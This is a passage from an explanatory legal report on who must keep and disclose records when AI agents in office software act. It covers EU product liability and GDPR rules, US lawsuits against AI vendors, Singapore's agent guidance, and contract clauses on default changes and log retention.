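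The firm's files can still matter in somebody else's claim. Suppose an assistant reorganises the drawings for a site in Dublin, a crew works from a superseded plan, and a worker is injured. The worker could sue the vendor if the assistant was less safe than people were entitled to expect. That would be hard to prove because an employee had asked the assistant to move the drawings.

The worker must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. According to the recitals, this can include documents that the vendor has to compile from information it holds. A history of the default and its rollout could well be one such document.

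If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The worker still has to prove the injury and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions and can also request disclosure from the worker.

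The phrase "at its disposal" weakens the disclosure duty. A vendor that deleted its rollout history after six months, under its normal schedule, can no longer disclose it. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, so the history can easily be gone before a claim is filed. Deletion can also hurt the vendor, which may need the same history to rebut a presumption.

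### American cases on defaults and vendors

US courts have mostly dealt with these questions under older privacy and discrimination laws. In *Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, two users alleged that Google turned on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet after first making it opt-in, according to the ClassAction.org report *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI*.

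Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026, as Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reported. The users had listed kinds of sensitive information that Gemini could have accessed, but hadn't identified any that it did access. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and the judge found that the users had not. She also refused to consider an order against future use, partly because the users could remove the risk by turning off the feature.

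The judge allowed the users to amend their complaint, so the dispute may continue, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). The ruling didn't decide whether leaving a default alone amounts to consent. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies, thinks the reasoning could apply widely to privacy claims about AI. If so, people will need evidence of what an agent did, and the company they are suing may be the only one that has it. The EU's disclosure rule would not entirely remove this obstacle, because it too requires a plausible claim first.

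In *Thele*, the existence of an off switch counted against the users. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, by contrast, a controller can't excuse an excessive default by saying that people could have changed it.

Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that, in a separate case over Chrome's data collection, a California judge let wiretap and privacy claims proceed in June 2026 because Google had not yet shown that users consented. The case doesn't concern AI, but a company that relies on consent to a default could face the same demand for proof.

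Two other California cases concern vendors whose customers used the software on other people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In July 2024 the judge let him pursue Workday as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI service analysed the calls. Google argued that it was only its customers' tool. In February 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

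Capability was enough in *Ambriz*, where it helped determine whether Google counted as an outsider to the call under California's wiretap law, but not in *Thele*, where the users had to show an injury. The *Mobley* and *Ambriz* rulings came early in each case, and neither established that the vendor had broken the law. Before relying on them, it is worth checking the court's docket for later decisions.

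Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU directive is stricter in this respect, because its presumption for withheld evidence doesn't require such intent.

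### Singapore's guidance on sharing the work

Some voluntary guidance comes closer to addressing agent logs than the legislation does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* and a companion report on managing the risks of agents after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. The companion report sets out ten principles, including auditability and traceable identity. It treats responsibility as shared among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects because none of them can make an agent reliable alone.

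A sensible division of logging duties along these lines would have the developer build the agent to record its decisions, and the deployer turn the recording on, keep the records and check them. In an office suite, the vendor would have to do more, since it also runs the servers and controls the rollout. A customer can cite the principles when negotiating, but a vendor does not break the law by ignoring them. Bengio and colleagues describe the main consensus as an agreement on research priorities, not a policy document.

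### What a contract can and cannot settle

The vendor and the firm can agree by contract on who keeps which log, how much notice the firm gets and who pays if something goes wrong, but they can't take away other people's rights. An injured person can claim under the Product Liability Directive regardless of the vendor's terms, and someone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim against the controller. In both cases, the contract affects only who ultimately bears the cost.

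Many vendors also publish a shared-responsibility statement, which typically makes the vendor responsible for running the service securely and the customer responsible for configuring it. Such a statement can make a vendor's default look like the customer's configuration. Amina should check whether the statement is part of the contract and which document prevails in a conflict.

Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the company's data protection addendum prevails over its other licensing terms. GitHub has its own agreement, and the addendum doesn't apply to any use of the Bing search engine within a product. When an agent searches the web through Bing, different terms can therefore cover that part of its work, so turning web search on or off changes the legal position as well as what the agent can do.

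Some choices exist only in the contract. By using Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, customers instruct Microsoft to use their data to train and develop its models, including through human review. Under the terms, customers who disagree must stop using the product. An inventory that lists only settings pages would miss this instruction, so it should also have a row for the contract.

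A customer with some bargaining power could ask for these clauses:

1. The vendor will give a named contact 60 days' written notice before it changes a default that lets an agent alter, delete or send content, or that gives another company access to customer data. If the customer doesn't reply, the old value stays in force.
2. Within ten working days of a request, the vendor will state when a feature reached or left the tenant and any named account, and which default applied on a given date.
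3. The vendor will let the customer export an activation record for each agent request.
4. The vendor will keep request records for 13 months and records of defaults and rollouts for ten years. It will preserve both for longer if the customer reports an incident.

The last sentence of the first clause is the most valuable because it protects the firm even if nobody reads the notice. It is also the sentence a vendor is most likely to refuse, since the vendor would have to maintain different defaults for different customers. A fair compromise would apply it only to agents that can change or delete shared files. The ten-year period in the fourth clause matches the usual outer limit for product liability claims, and the records it covers contain little or no personal data.

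A firm the size of Ruth's will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still turn the second clause into a question for the vendor before buying, and keep the answer. The EU's AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These would not cover an ordinary office agent, but customers could borrow the wording.

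### Duties, records and gaps

| Duty | Holder | Record needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only necessary personal data by default (GDPR, Article 25) | Controller, usually the customer | Dated decision on each setting, with the reason | The vendor that chose the default usually has no duty under this article |
| Announce new processors (GDPR, Article 28) | Vendor, as processor | The notice, its date of arrival and the customer's answer | Doesn't cover a new power that involves no new company |
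| Build in logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic event log | Not yet in force, excludes most office agents, and doesn't mention settings |
| Keep logs for at least six months (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Dated exports that show the system is covered | Not yet in force; a 180-day log falls short; control may be unclear |
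| Help a customer that becomes a provider (AI Act, Article 25) | Original provider | Technical documentation and known failure modes | Not yet in force; the vendor can avoid it by ruling out high-risk use |
| Disclose evidence (Product Liability Directive) | Usually the manufacturer; the claimant too if the court orders it | Default history, rollout history and software version | Companies can't claim, and the vendor may have deleted the records |
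| Preserve evidence for a US lawsuit (Rule 37(e)) | Any party that expects the lawsuit | Preservation notice and unaltered exports | A vendor outside the lawsuit may let its logs expire |
| Give notice of default changes and supply rollout history | Vendor, if the contract requires it | Notices and written replies | Standard terms may contain no such clause |
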